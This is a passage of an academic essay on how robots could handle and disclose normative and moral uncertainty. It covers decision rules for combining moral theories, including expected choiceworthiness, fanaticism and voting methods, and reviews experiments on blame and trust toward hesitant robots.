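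Norms can also change after a robot has learned them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people in much of Europe stopped shaking hands within a few weeks. A robot that had learned its greetings in 2019 would still have been very confident that it should offer its hand, and its confidence would have seemed justified in a test based on answers from 2019.

Learning continuously helps, but learning faster also makes a robot easier to mislead. Suppose a robot that uses the updating rule from Sarathy and colleagues is certain that handshakes are permitted, and then everyone it observes starts to reject them. If each new observation has a weight of 0.1, the robot's estimate falls below 0.5 after seven observations. With a weight of 0.01, this takes 69. The higher weight lets the robot adapt sooner if a pandemic has changed the norm, but the robot might also abandon a good norm after meeting seven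 rude people. At first, it can't tell whether people who break a norm are misbehaving or starting a change that everyone else will follow.

Some norms survive only because people wrongly assume that others support them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In research published in 1996, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but took part because they thought their friends approved of it. A robot that learned from what these students did and said in public would be confident that heavy drinking was acceptable among them. Its confidence would be correct, because a norm can exist without people privately liking it. But the robot would miss that many of the students would like to be rid of the norm.

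### Whether a robot should signal doubt about the norm itself

A robot might have reason to tell people that a norm is doubtful, even when it is sure that an action complies with it. If it follows an unpopular norm without comment, it adds to the impression that everyone supports the norm, and people who dislike it may feel more isolated. But if the robot questions norms openly, it might weaken ones that people value, and its opinion would reflect the views of whoever trained it.

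A robot that suspects a norm is outdated or belongs to a different group is unsure which norm applies here and now. It can express this ordinary normative uncertainty with a question such as "Do people here shake hands?" Pluralistic ignorance is harder to deal with, because people's private dislike of a norm doesn't show in the behaviour the robot learns from. Unless someone has surveyed them anonymously, the robot would be guessing if it said that the norm lacked support.

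In all three cases, the robot can say where it learned the norm. The receptionist could tell its supervisor, "I ask visitors to uncover their faces because twelve members of staff told me to in 2023." This lets the supervisor see that nobody consulted the visitors and that the answers are several years old, without the robot criticising the norm. The supervisor is a better person to tell than a visitor, who can't change the rule and may take the explanation as an excuse. A norm that people sincerely support may still be wrong. A record of where the norm came from can't settle whether it is wrong, because that depends on how much credence the robot should give to competing moral theories.

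## What a robot can report when moral theories disagree

A robot could know every relevant fact and every local norm and still be unsure whether an action is right, because moral theories disagree. *Moral Uncertainty* sets out a way to decide in such cases, and several researchers who study how to build moral decision-making into machines (machine ethics) have adopted it. The method produces several numbers a robot could report, but a listener could easily misunderstand any of them.

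### Credences and choiceworthiness

The robot first gives each moral theory a credence, its degree of belief in that theory, so that the credences add up to 1. Each theory then has a score for every available action. This score is the action's choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each action a, the robot multiplies each theory's score by the theory's credence and adds up the results:

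W(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + … + CₙWₙ(a).

The robot then chooses the action with the highest total, a rule philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. The rule treats moral doubt like doubt about facts, with credences in place of probabilities and choiceworthiness in place of value. *Moral Uncertainty* defends it as the default for theories whose scores are comparable.

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality, and he adapted this framework to do so. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, summarise his two reasons. First, if a machine has to follow a single theory, the engineers, policymakers and philosophers who disagree about theories will struggle to cooperate on building it. Second, when serious people are divided among many theories, any one theory a designer picks is unlikely to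 be right. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which support was split almost evenly between consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes (32%), deontology, which judges them by duties and rules (31%), and virtue ethics, which starts from good character (37%).

The argument about cooperation would justify a compromise even if everyone involved were certain of their own view. Only the argument about error gives a reason for doubt, and it doesn't show that a robot should tell anyone about that doubt.

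### Eighty per cent sure, and still withholding

Suppose the patient's adult daughter, from the earlier example, is about to buy her mother a painkiller and asks the care robot which medicines her mother already takes. An answer would probably prevent a dangerous mix of drugs, but the patient has never said her daughter may know and isn't answering her phone. Under Theory A, only outcomes matter, and telling the daughter scores +1. Under Theory B, nobody may override a patient's control over her own information, and telling the daughter scores −10. Withholding the answer scores 0 under both.

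If the robot has a credence of 0.8 in theory A and 0.2 in theory B, the total for telling is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2.

The total for withholding is 0, so the robot withholds, even though it is 80% confident that telling is right.

The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier robot, which was 80% sure it had permission, faced a harm ten times the benefit, and did best by asking. Here nobody can tell the robot which theory is true, but asking the patient would still help if she answered the phone. Theory B counts telling as wrong only if it overrides her, so if she agreed, both theories would favour telling.

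While she can't be reached, it is unclear which figure the robot should give the daughter. "I am 80% sure that I should tell you" is accurate, but anyone who hears it will expect an answer, and may think the robot is broken or obstinate when none comes. The total of −1.2 means nothing to her. It isn't a probability, and doubling every score would change it to −2.4 without changing the decision.

The robot's confidence that its own choice is permitted is no easier to state. *Moral Uncertainty* generally calls an action permissible only if no available alternative is more choiceworthy. By that standard, theory A forbids withholding, so the robot considers its choice only 20% likely to be permitted. But with the same scores, theory A could instead treat telling as kind but not required. Withholding would then be permitted under both theories, and the robot should be 100% confident that it is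 permitted.

No single figure does the job, because the decision depends on both how likely the robot is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be. An honest signal has to convey both:

> "I think it would probably be right to tell you. But if I'm mistaken, I would be doing your mother a serious wrong, so I won't tell you without her permission."

A supervisor could also use the credence at which the decision would change. With these scores, the robot tells the daughter only if its credence in theory A is above 10/11, or about 0.91. If the log gives this threshold next to the robot's actual credence of 0.8, the supervisor can see how close the case was, which she couldn't tell from 0.8 or −1.2 alone.

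### How an unlikely theory can decide the outcome

At a credence of 0.2, theory B determines the choice whenever its penalty for telling exceeds 4. The penalty must exceed 99 at a credence of 0.01, and 9,999 at 0.0001. A large enough penalty outweighs everything else however small the credence, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a disagreement between moral theories with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms in a burning building. In the right room, the robot can see a collapsed person who will die without its help. The left room has four residents, and the robot estimates a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory, under which the robot should save as many lives as possible, favours the left room because the robot would save two people on average. A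 deontological theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue a person in immediate danger favours the right room.

| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontological theory | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Weighted sum | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it has only 1% credence in the theory behind that choice. If it had told the fire crew that it had 99% credence in utilitarianism, they would have looked for it in the wrong room.

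Szabo and colleagues call a rule for combining moral theories k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions it starts with, someone could add further theories with a total credence of at most k that settle the ranking of the actions on their own. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small. They don't say how little credence is too little to decide a case, so their definition leaves open whether the care robot's decision is fanatical. But a one-in-five chance of seriously wronging a patient looks more like a reason for ordinary caution.

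The rule fails when a theory's penalty is infinite. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying scores minus infinity under that theory, then by the rule he shouldn't lie. But Doug should also have some tiny credence in a theory that makes it infinitely wrong to let the ten people die. Then both options total minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them.

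*Moral Uncertainty* replies that doubt about facts raises the same problem, since nobody should be completely certain that going to church doesn't lead to an infinitely good heaven. A solution for facts will probably work for morality too. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a designer, because by the book's own account nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

Szabo and colleagues suggest two replacements for the weighted sum. One is a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme scores for each action, up to a chosen share of credence at each end. With a share of 10%, the firefighting robot ignores the deontological scores and goes left. The care robot would still withhold with a 10% trim, because theory B has 20% of the credence, but it would tell the daughter with a 20% trim. The other replacement ranks actions by their median score, weighted by credence,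 and is never fanatical. Its drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence always determines the ranking, so the care robot would tell the daughter even if theory B scored telling at −10,000.

### Putting theories on one scale

All these sums assume that a point under theory A is worth the same as a point under theory B. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in millionths of a util, the theory with the smaller unit will have far too much influence. If the care robot's designer had scored telling at +20 instead of +1 under theory A, the total would be +14 and the robot would speak. Nothing the robot could observe would show which score was correct.

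According to *Moral Uncertainty*, each rescaled version of a theory is a separate theory, and people should divide their credence among the versions using intuitions about cases and more theoretical arguments. Suppose half of the robot's credence in theory A goes to a version that scores telling at +1 and half to a version that scores it at +10. The total is then 0.4 + 4 − 2 = 2.4, and the robot tells the daughter. It would still report 80% confidence in judging by outcomes, but that report omits how the 80% was divided between the two versions, which decided the case.

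This approach also makes Doug's case less hopeless. He could set the scale so that the two theories agree on how bad lying is, instead of on how good it is to save a life. Saving lives would then matter only as a tie-breaker under the absolutist theory. *Moral Uncertainty* describes this as less natural, but Doug needs to give it only 1/99 of the credence he gives absolutism for the rule to favour lying.

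Bogosian's procedure for machines avoids choosing a common scale. As Takeshita and colleagues describe it, the machine first merges any theories whose scores are comparable. If a theory only ranks actions, each action's score is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The machine then divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures their spread, so that theories with huge numbers don't dominate. It then weights the scores by credence and adds them up. If theory B only ranks withholding above telling, telling scores −1 and withholding +1. Theory A's scores, measured from their average and divided by their standard deviation, are +1 for telling and −1 for withholding. With credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, telling totals 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot speaks.

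### Voting between theories

Ecoffet and Lehman extended this idea to agents that make one decision after another. Their principle of "proportional say" gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large its scores are. They tested two ways of applying it in simple simulations of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. In the basic version, the agent can throw a switch that sends the trolley towards one bystander instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the deontological theory counts only the people the agent harms by acting.

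In Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget of votes, and a separate learning program casts them for or against actions to bring about outcomes that are better under that theory. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the winning action. In the basic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track, because both programs used their whole budget. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, with the stakes of the second unknown, the programs sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the result.

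Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another scenario, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. Utilitarianism favoured pushing, which harmed only one person, and deontology favoured doing nothing. Diverting the trolley was a tolerable compromise under both theories, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts of training.

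As a middle option, the care robot could warn the daughter that some painkillers are dangerous for her mother, without naming any medicines. Suppose this option scores +0.7 under theory A and −1 under theory B. Its weighted sum is 0.36, which is higher than the sum for either telling or withholding. Under Nash voting or the median rule, the robot would presumably tell the daughter everything instead.

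Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, divides each theory's scores by their typical spread across all the decisions the agent faces. A theory therefore has more influence over a decision that is unusually important by that theory's standards. The method doesn't let programs vote tactically.

Suppose the care robot faces 100 choices between two actions, and theory A's scores for the two actions always differ by 1. If theory B's scores differ by 10 every time, its standard deviation is 5, while theory A's is 0.5. The case for telling is then 0.8 × 1/0.5 − 0.2 × 10/5 = 1.2, and the robot tells the daughter. But if theory B's scores differ by 10 only in this case and by 1 in the other 99, its standard deviation falls to about 0.71. The case for telling becomes 1.6 − 2.8 = −1.2, and the robot does not tell her. Variance voting therefore gives a large score difference more weight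 when such differences are rare in a theory than when they occur in every choice.

In the trolley simulations, variance voting responded to the number of people at risk and chose the compromise when the credences were similar. It did worse when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a great many people. Neither theory would ever recommend this action, but its presence made the agent more likely to do nothing. Doomsday scored so badly under utilitarianism that the differences between the theory's other scores became small by comparison, and utilitarianism lost influence. The same thing could happen to the care robot. Variance voting would have it tell the daughter if its only options were to tell her or withhold the information, but would have it withhold if it also considered throwing the medicines away, scored at −100 by theory A and −20 by theory B.

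No voting method can avoid every such flaw. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that unless one theory always decides, a voting method that doesn't use chance will sometimes choose an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative, or change its choice because of an option that no theory favors.

With the same credences and scores, the care robot's choice between telling and withholding depends on the rule:

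| Rule | The robot's choice |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Withhold |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | Withhold |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | Tell |
| Weighted median | Tell |
| Nash voting | Tell |
| Variance voting, theory B's stakes always this high | Tell |
| Variance voting, theory B's stakes rarely this high | Withhold |

A supervisor who knows that the robot gives theory A 80% credence can't predict what it will do unless she also knows the rule it uses to choose actions when theories disagree. The robot might even be unsure which rule is right. Sepielli (2018) treats this as one of the most serious worries about handling moral doubt like factual doubt, because uncertainty about how to act under uncertainty can lead to an endless regress of further uncertainty. In practice a designer has to end the regress at some level, and the robot can report which level that is.

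### Letting the situation change the credences

So far the robot's credences have stayed the same in every situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that they should vary with the situation. They would give less weight to a theory that depends on predicting consequences when the robot has little time or computing power to predict them. They would also give less weight to a theory made of fixed rules in situations the rules weren't written for, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles.

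In Szabo and Modgil's example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country must save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a large supply of scarce insulin in the left. It begins with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its forecast of how long the blockade will last is unreliable, so they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 when the robot evaluates the left room. That gives 0.06 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling to add up to 1. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4 because the robot can reliably predict that it would save one patient.

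A more cautious formula caps the utilitarian credence at 0.1 before rescaling. The weighted sum is then 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. But with Szabo and Modgil's scores, the robot would also have saved the patient under the original credences, which give 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

If a robot uses different credences for different actions, it can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and another scores them at 4 and 3. Both favour the left. If the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted sums are 2.2 for the left and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with the weighted sum under both of their formulas. They compare it to Simpson's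 paradox, in which a pattern found in every part of a data set reverses in the whole. For example, a university could admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall, if more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't make the choice easier to defend. A robot explaining its choice to the fire crew would have to say that every theory it took seriously favoured the other room.

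Adjusting credences in this way also blurs the difference between moral and factual doubt. If the care robot is unsure whether the daughter will buy the dangerous painkiller, telling her has a lower expected benefit, so theory A's score for telling should fall. The robot's credence in theory A should stay the same, because it has learned nothing about whether outcomes are what matter. If it lowers that credence instead, it will report a moral doubt when its doubt is about what the daughter plans to buy, which it could ask her.

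### Estimating credences from people's choices

A designer also needs a source for the credences. In *Computer Says I Don't Know*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) replace a theory's credence with the share of a population that holds a particular set of moral preferences. They estimate these shares from people's choices, using an experiment in which 99 Dutch car commuters each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths.

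A statistical model sorted the commuters into three groups. About 14% cared almost entirely about lower taxes. About 65% wanted improvements on every measure, especially fewer injuries, and about 22% cared most about travel time. Four or more groups did better on the standard statistical test, but Martinho and colleagues chose three because they were easier to interpret and a fourth improved the fit only slightly.

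They then compared an imaginary AI system that used these three groups with one that treated everyone as having the same preferences. The two systems ranked the original 16 policies identically, but they chose differently in 85 (1.7%) of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies. In one of these 85 pairs, the system with three groups chose a safe but slow policy, while the other chose a faster one that caused more deaths.

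Both systems add up the scores and pick a policy, and neither ever answers "I don't know", despite the paper's title. But a system could still disclose how the three groups differ, even when the differences don't change its choice. For example, one policy raised taxes and travel time but reduced injuries and deaths. It scored 3.6 in the largest group, −0.4 among people who cared most about time and −2.4 among those who cared about tax. The combined score of 1.9 doesn't show this disagreement, so a system could report the three scores separately.

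These may not be moral disagreements. A commuter who votes for lower car tax may just want to save money. Martinho and colleagues don't link the groups to particular moral theories, so a robot that used their method should say that people want different things, not that it is unsure what is right.

### Whose doubt the robot is reporting

The credences in all of these systems come from people rather than from the machine's own moral reasoning. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that a designer fixes them in advance, perhaps from personal belief or a survey. Szabo and colleagues and Martinho and colleagues base them on the share of the public that holds each moral view. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because the survey of philosophers showed roughly equal support for them.

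This leads to the objection that the care robot misleads the daughter when it says "I am 80% sure that I should tell you". The statement implies that the robot has weighed the arguments and might respond to a better one, but somebody typed in 0.8, and nothing the daughter says will change it. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, holds that a machine can be both generally intelligent and good only if it makes its own moral judgements. The robot has made none by that standard, and reporting the number as its own doubt misdescribes where the number came from. The objection holds whether or not machines could ever have moral reasons of their own.

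The robot can answer it by naming the source. Depending on where the 0.8 came from, it could say:

- "The company that built me gives most weight to preventing harm, and some to your mother's privacy."
- "In a survey, four in five people said that preventing harm should come first here."
- "Most of the ethicists my designers consulted would tell you."

Naming the source also lets a supervisor check the robot's claim. The supervisor can find out whether a survey took place, whom it asked and whether four in five people gave the reported answer. A claim that theory A is true can't be checked this way, because no event will ever show that it was. For the same reason, a robot can't be well or badly calibrated about moral theories in the way it can be about visitors' identities. Popular support for a theory doesn't make it true, just as the share of people who accept an action is not the probability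 that it is permitted.

The robot should also name the source of its scores, because the −10 matters as much as the 0.8. To get the utilitarian scores, Takeshita and colleagues trained a language model on ratings by online workers who weren't specialists in ethics. The workers judged only how well off the person described in a sentence was, whereas utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone an action affects. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't fully represent the theory, so a robot that attributed such a score to utilitarianism would be giving the wrong source.

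A supervisor could act on these details, though the daughter at the door may have little use for them. Ecoffet and Lehman show how to train an agent in simulation on many credences, so that its designers can change them later without retraining it. A supervisor with access to that setting could replace the manufacturer's 0.8 with a figure she was willing to defend, and check whether the robot would then have told the daughter.

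## What expressed doubt does to blame and trust

Telling people that it is unsure changes their opinion of a robot as well as what they know. A patient whose care robot says "I'm not sure I may tell him this" might respect its openness or ask why it went ahead anyway. Researchers have measured such reactions mainly as blame for what a robot did and trust in what it will do next. Most of these experiments concern doubt about facts or performance, not norms.

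### A hesitant robot and the footbridge

The most direct evidence comes from Stellmach and Lindner's 2018 pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*. They showed 80 German speakers a video of Immanuel, a 3D-printed robotic head with movable eyes and jaw, beside a drawing of the footbridge dilemma. In this dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless someone stops it by pushing a large man off a bridge, killing him.

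Immanuel described the dilemma to every participant in the same way, then said it would push the man. In one version it said so plainly. In the other it added "hm", "I think" and "probably", spoke more slowly with longer pauses, moved its head from side to side and looked at the viewer less. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much blame the robot would deserve if it pushed him, and said whether pushing would be morally wrong.

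Stellmach and Lindner had predicted more blame for the hesitant robot. Among all 80 participants, the median blame rating was 4 for both versions, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). They then left out 27 participants, reasoning that people who already knew the trolley problem might have made up their minds before the robot spoke. Among the other 53, the median was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = 0.029).

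This is weak evidence because Stellmach and Lindner examined the smaller group only after the main test had failed, and a researcher who can choose whom to leave out has more than one chance of finding an effect. They also tested only for a rise in blame. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.058, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

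Excluding participants did not change the size of the effect much either. The reported statistics imply that, if one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the hesitant robot would assign more blame about 60% of the time in the full sample and 65% in the smaller one, counting ties as half. Both figures would be 50% if hesitation made no difference. The data hint at a modest rise in blame overall, but they don't establish that familiarity with the dilemma matters.

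Judgements of the action itself hardly differed. Among people who saw the confident robot, 73% said pushing the man was wrong, compared with 77% of those who saw the hesitant one. The study was too small to detect a gap that small, and a further test could rule out only a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

Participants also rated the robot on 24 adjectives. Hesitation made almost no difference to its average scores out of 5 for competence (2.81 when confident, 2.80 when hesitant), warmth (1.65 and 1.64) or morality (2.87 and 2.86). Most participants had just heard the robot choose something they thought wrong, and Stellmach and Lindner suspect that this settled their view of it whether or not it hesitated. If so, designers can't tell from these scores whether doubt would make a robot look incompetent to people who agree with its choice.

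### Why the blame might rise

Stellmach and Lindner made their prediction because earlier research had found that people blame a humanlike robot more than a mechanical-looking one for sacrificing one person to save five, and a robot that hesitates may seem more human. Stellmach and Lindner (2019), a journal article with the same title, reports two experiments. They again found more blame for the uncertain robot among people new to the dilemma. The second experiment suggests that people saw the uncertain robot as more humanlike, and that this statistically accounted for the higher blame.

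Mediation of this kind suggests a cause but can't establish it. People may first decide that a robot deserves blame and then describe it as more human, because they normally reserve blame for people. The pilot may also be one of the article's two experiments, so these results shouldn't be counted as three separate confirmations.

The pilot study offers another explanation. The hesitant robot took longer to answer, so viewers may have thought it had carefully weighed the consequences. People tend to excuse a harmful act more readily when it is impulsive.

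Participants may also have judged the robot reckless, because it seemed to realise that pushing the man might be wrong but would have pushed him anyway.

### What one unpopular choice cannot show

Both versions of Immanuel chose to push, while 66 of the 80 participants said they would not. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of doubt from the effect of doubt followed by an unpopular choice. A robot that hesitated and then left the man alone might have received less blame than a confident one that did the same, or just as much. Stellmach and Lindner propose adding a robot that does nothing and testing a dilemma with a less obvious answer, such as one about lying.

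Immanuel's "probably" was also vague. It could mean that the robot was unsure what was right, unsure that the man's body would stop the trolley, or unsure what it would do. Only the first is normative uncertainty. Immanuel also spoke slowly and averted its gaze while hedging, so the study doesn't show whether a robot that calmly said "I am 60% sure that this is permitted" would receive any extra blame.

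Disclosure is useful mostly because people can answer the robot, correct it or stop it, and nobody in the dilemma could. The pilot study measured reactions to a robot that voices doubt but sticks to its plan, which supporters of disclosure would rarely recommend.

### Whether more blame is a cost

Real robots sometimes hesitate and then break a norm. In September 2022 a delivery robot paused at the police tape around a crime scene and then crossed it. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* reports that onlookers were confused and that a video of the incident set off public concern about the technology's reliability. People might have objected just as much if the robot had never paused.

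If people do blame a robot more when it voices doubt and acts anyway, that may be fair. Most people judge someone who knowingly risks harming others more severely than someone who never noticed the risk. A care robot that says it is 80% sure it is allowed to read the medicine list aloud, and then reads it, has taken a risk it could have avoided by asking. Given the harms and benefits assumed in the earlier calculation, it should have asked. The patient would be right to blame it more because it had doubts, and complaints like hers would push designers to build robots that ask first.

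By the same reasoning, a robot deserves no extra blame for acting despite its stated doubts if it had no better option, as when the ambulance crew needs the list and nobody can give permission. Any honest agent would have those doubts, so extra blame would punish the robot for mentioning them.

A more serious problem is that people can react only to doubt they know about. Suppose two care robots are each 60% sure they may tell a patient's brother about her medicines. Both read him the list, but only one says it is unsure. The silent robot has behaved worse, but if people blame the open one more, a manufacturer that wants to avoid complaints has a reason to sell the silent one. The extra blame is then a real disadvantage of disclosure, even if each person reacts reasonably to what they heard. A record of the robot's confidence could reduce this disadvantage, because a patient who later read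 that the silent robot had been only 60% sure might well blame it more than the open one.

How much this should worry designers depends on why blame rises. If people are reacting to recklessness, the extra blame should disappear when the robot asks first and follows the answer. If they are reacting to humanlikeness, the extra blame should appear even when a confident robot says "hm" for no reason, and it should shrink when a robot shows its doubt as a number on a screen. In that case, designers could avoid most of the extra blame by leaving out fillers like "hm". The 2019 article favours the humanlikeness explanation, but both could be partly right, since people may need to see something like a mind in a robot before they can call it reckless.

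Participants rated only the robot's share of blame, so the ratings don't show whether blaming Immanuel made people less inclined to blame whoever built it. This matters because a robot can't pay compensation or feel ashamed.

### Hesitation can pass for refusal or fear

People may also mistake what a hesitating robot means. When someone answers an invitation with "um, I'll let you know", the host often concludes that they aren't coming. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether listeners interpret a robot's hesitation the same way. In their first experiment, 63 people watched videos of a humanoid robot answering a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes hesitantly. In a memory test afterwards, participants were significantly more likely to take the hesitant answers for rejections. Another 59 people heard the same conversations presented as being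 between two humans, and showed a bias of similar size.

These were ordinary requests that raised no doubt about norms. If the bias extends to doubt about norms, a husband who hears the care robot say "Um, I think I can tell you that" may later remember that it refused. The same bias might have led the people who watched Immanuel to hear "hm, probably" as reluctance. They would then have been judging a robot that seemed ready to kill a man even though it didn't want to.

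People can misread movement in similar ways. In Bector and colleagues' study of a robot arm with uncertain perception, 34 of the 55 participants recognised the hesitant trajectory as hesitant, but 14 took it for fearful. When participants described that trajectory in their own words, before seeing any options, they most often called it "confused". Longer pauses and more retreats made the arm look both more hesitant and more frightened, so a designer who exaggerates the movement to make doubt unmistakable may end up conveying fear.

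Bector and colleagues didn't measure trust or blame, but they cite earlier work in which observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a smaller chance of success. Observers would be wrong to draw that conclusion about an arm that has stopped only because it may lack permission.

### Lower trust and better-placed trust

Experiments often test whether a robot gains or loses trust by expressing doubt. Neither result is good unless people trust the robot when it is right.

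Suppose the care robot makes 100 judgements about what it may tell visitors. It is confident about 70, of which 68 are right, and unsure about the other 30, of which 15 are right. That makes 83 correct judgements and 17 wrong ones. The patient can accept a judgement or check it herself, and checking reveals any mistake. The table compares three robots with this record. The first never signals doubt, the second signals it in the 30 cases where it is unsure, and the third signals it in 30 cases picked at random.

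| Robot's signals | Judgements she accepts | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 83 of 83 | 17 of 17 |
| Doubt when unsure | 70 | 68 of 83 | 2 of 17 |
| Doubt at random | 70 | About 58 of 83 | About 12 of 17 |

Signals of doubt lower her trust by the same amount in the second and third rows, from 100 acceptances to 70. Her trust is better placed only in the second row, where she accepts 82% of the robot's correct judgements and 12% of its wrong ones, a gap of 70 percentage points. With random signals she accepts about 70% of both, so the gap is zero. A questionnaire about how much she trusts the robot could easily produce the same score in both cases.

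Researchers can tell whether trust is better placed only if they know when the robot was right and when people relied on it. Few of the studies of expressed doubt recorded both.

### A drone that states its certainty

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, studied doubt about facts. They ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 soldiers, who watched first-person videos of two searches of abandoned buildings. In each building, a drone flew ahead and reported whether the next floor was safe. One drone gave only this report, while the other added a percentage, such as 80% certainty that there was danger.

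Both drones gave correct advice on the first floor. On the second, they wrongly announced that the way was clear, and the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. The drone that gave percentages had said it was 70% certain. Participants rated their trust before the error, after it, and after the drone's advice on the third floor.

Averaged over the three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, civilians trusted the drone with percentages more than the one without (3.62 against 3.36), and so did soldiers (3.54 against 3.35). Among civilians, the percentages made no difference to trust before the error but reduced the fall in trust after it. Civilians rated the drone with percentages 0.43 points higher than the other just after the error and 0.35 points higher at the end. Kox and colleagues found no reliable sign of this effect among soldiers.

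A smaller fall in trust is partly justified. A drone that reports 70% certainty signals that it will be wrong about three times in ten, so one mistake counts less against it than against a drone that signaled no doubt. But a single mistake can't show whether the 70% was accurate. A drone that attached "70%" to every report, without calculating anything, would have lost just as little trust.

The two drones also performed equally well, so the extra trust can't be due to a difference in how often they were right. Kox and colleagues define calibrated trust as a balance between how trustworthy an agent seems and how trustworthy it is, and they warn against treating more trust as a goal. Their experiment measured only how trustworthy the drones seemed. Participants watched recorded videos, so they couldn't have moved more carefully when the drone was less sure.

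Kox and colleagues describe an earlier driving experiment that comes closer. Drivers who could see how uncertain their automated car was spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when needed. They relied on the car more when it was performing well and less when it wasn't, as drivers with better-placed trust should. But the car's uncertainty was about its performance, and the drivers soon saw whether they had been right to intervene. A patient may never learn that her care robot misjudged a norm, so often there would be no loss of trust for a stated percentage to reduce.

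### A robot that gives way

Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, directly compared people's reliance on a robot with its accuracy. Participants saw two dots flash on a tablet, marked their estimate of the distance between them, and then saw a partner's estimate. They could give a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. One group believed the partner was iCub, a humanoid robot they had met beforehand, and the other believed it was a computer. The reported effect sizes imply about 25 people in each group.

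The same program produced the robot's and the computer's estimates, and it was more accurate on average than any of the participants. People still trusted themselves more, moving only 35% of the way towards the robot's answer and 26% of the way towards the computer's.

In the next part of the experiment, participants and partners took turns to give the final answer. On its turns, the partner either stayed close to its own estimate or deferred by moving far towards the participant's. When the robot deferred, participants' average error rose by roughly two percentage points, from about 19% of the true length, and their own estimates drifted further from the robot's. Zonca and colleagues conclude that participants took the robot's deference as a sign of incompetence and stopped learning from it. When the partner was a computer that deferred, participants improved instead.

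Although participants lost confidence in the deferential robot, they moved towards its estimates as much as before in their final answers, which they believed it could see. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people felt obliged to return the consideration the robot had shown them. Participants relied less on the robot when they knew that the cooperation was about to end, but this drop was not reliably larger than the one in the computer group, so the explanation remains tentative.

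The robot made people's trust less well placed by giving way, because they learned less from a partner that knew more than they did. A researcher who looked only at the final answers would have missed this effect.

However, the robot never said it was unsure. It only changed its answer, and participants had to guess why. Deferring is also less likely to look incompetent when the question is about norms. A partner that abandons a good estimate of a gap's length seems to lack skill, because nobody has authority over the length. But the patient has authority over her own medical information, so a robot that changes its decision when she says no is doing its job. People would be right to think less of the robot if it deferred as easily to her brother.

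### Strangers and a stuck robot

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* was a field study of doubt about facts. Its researchers drove a robot resembling a delivery vehicle around three places on a university campus and stopped it in front of a puddle full of leaves, as if it couldn't tell whether to go on. A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a request for help.

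In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times. The researchers interviewed people from 24 of these encounters. Ten participants said they now trusted the robot more, six said its uncertainty made little difference, and one said they trusted it less. Some of those who trusted it more thought the robot was intelligent to notice its limits and ask for help. Others liked that people still had a part in its decisions.

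These answers come from a very select group, since the researchers' traffic counts imply that about 13,000 people passed the robot and most never stopped. Of the 21 people who noticed the robot but left without helping, nine said they hadn't realised it needed help. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty but walked on, in some cases because they felt it was someone else's property. The study didn't compare this robot with a confident one, and the helpers had nothing to lose if it was wrong about the puddle.

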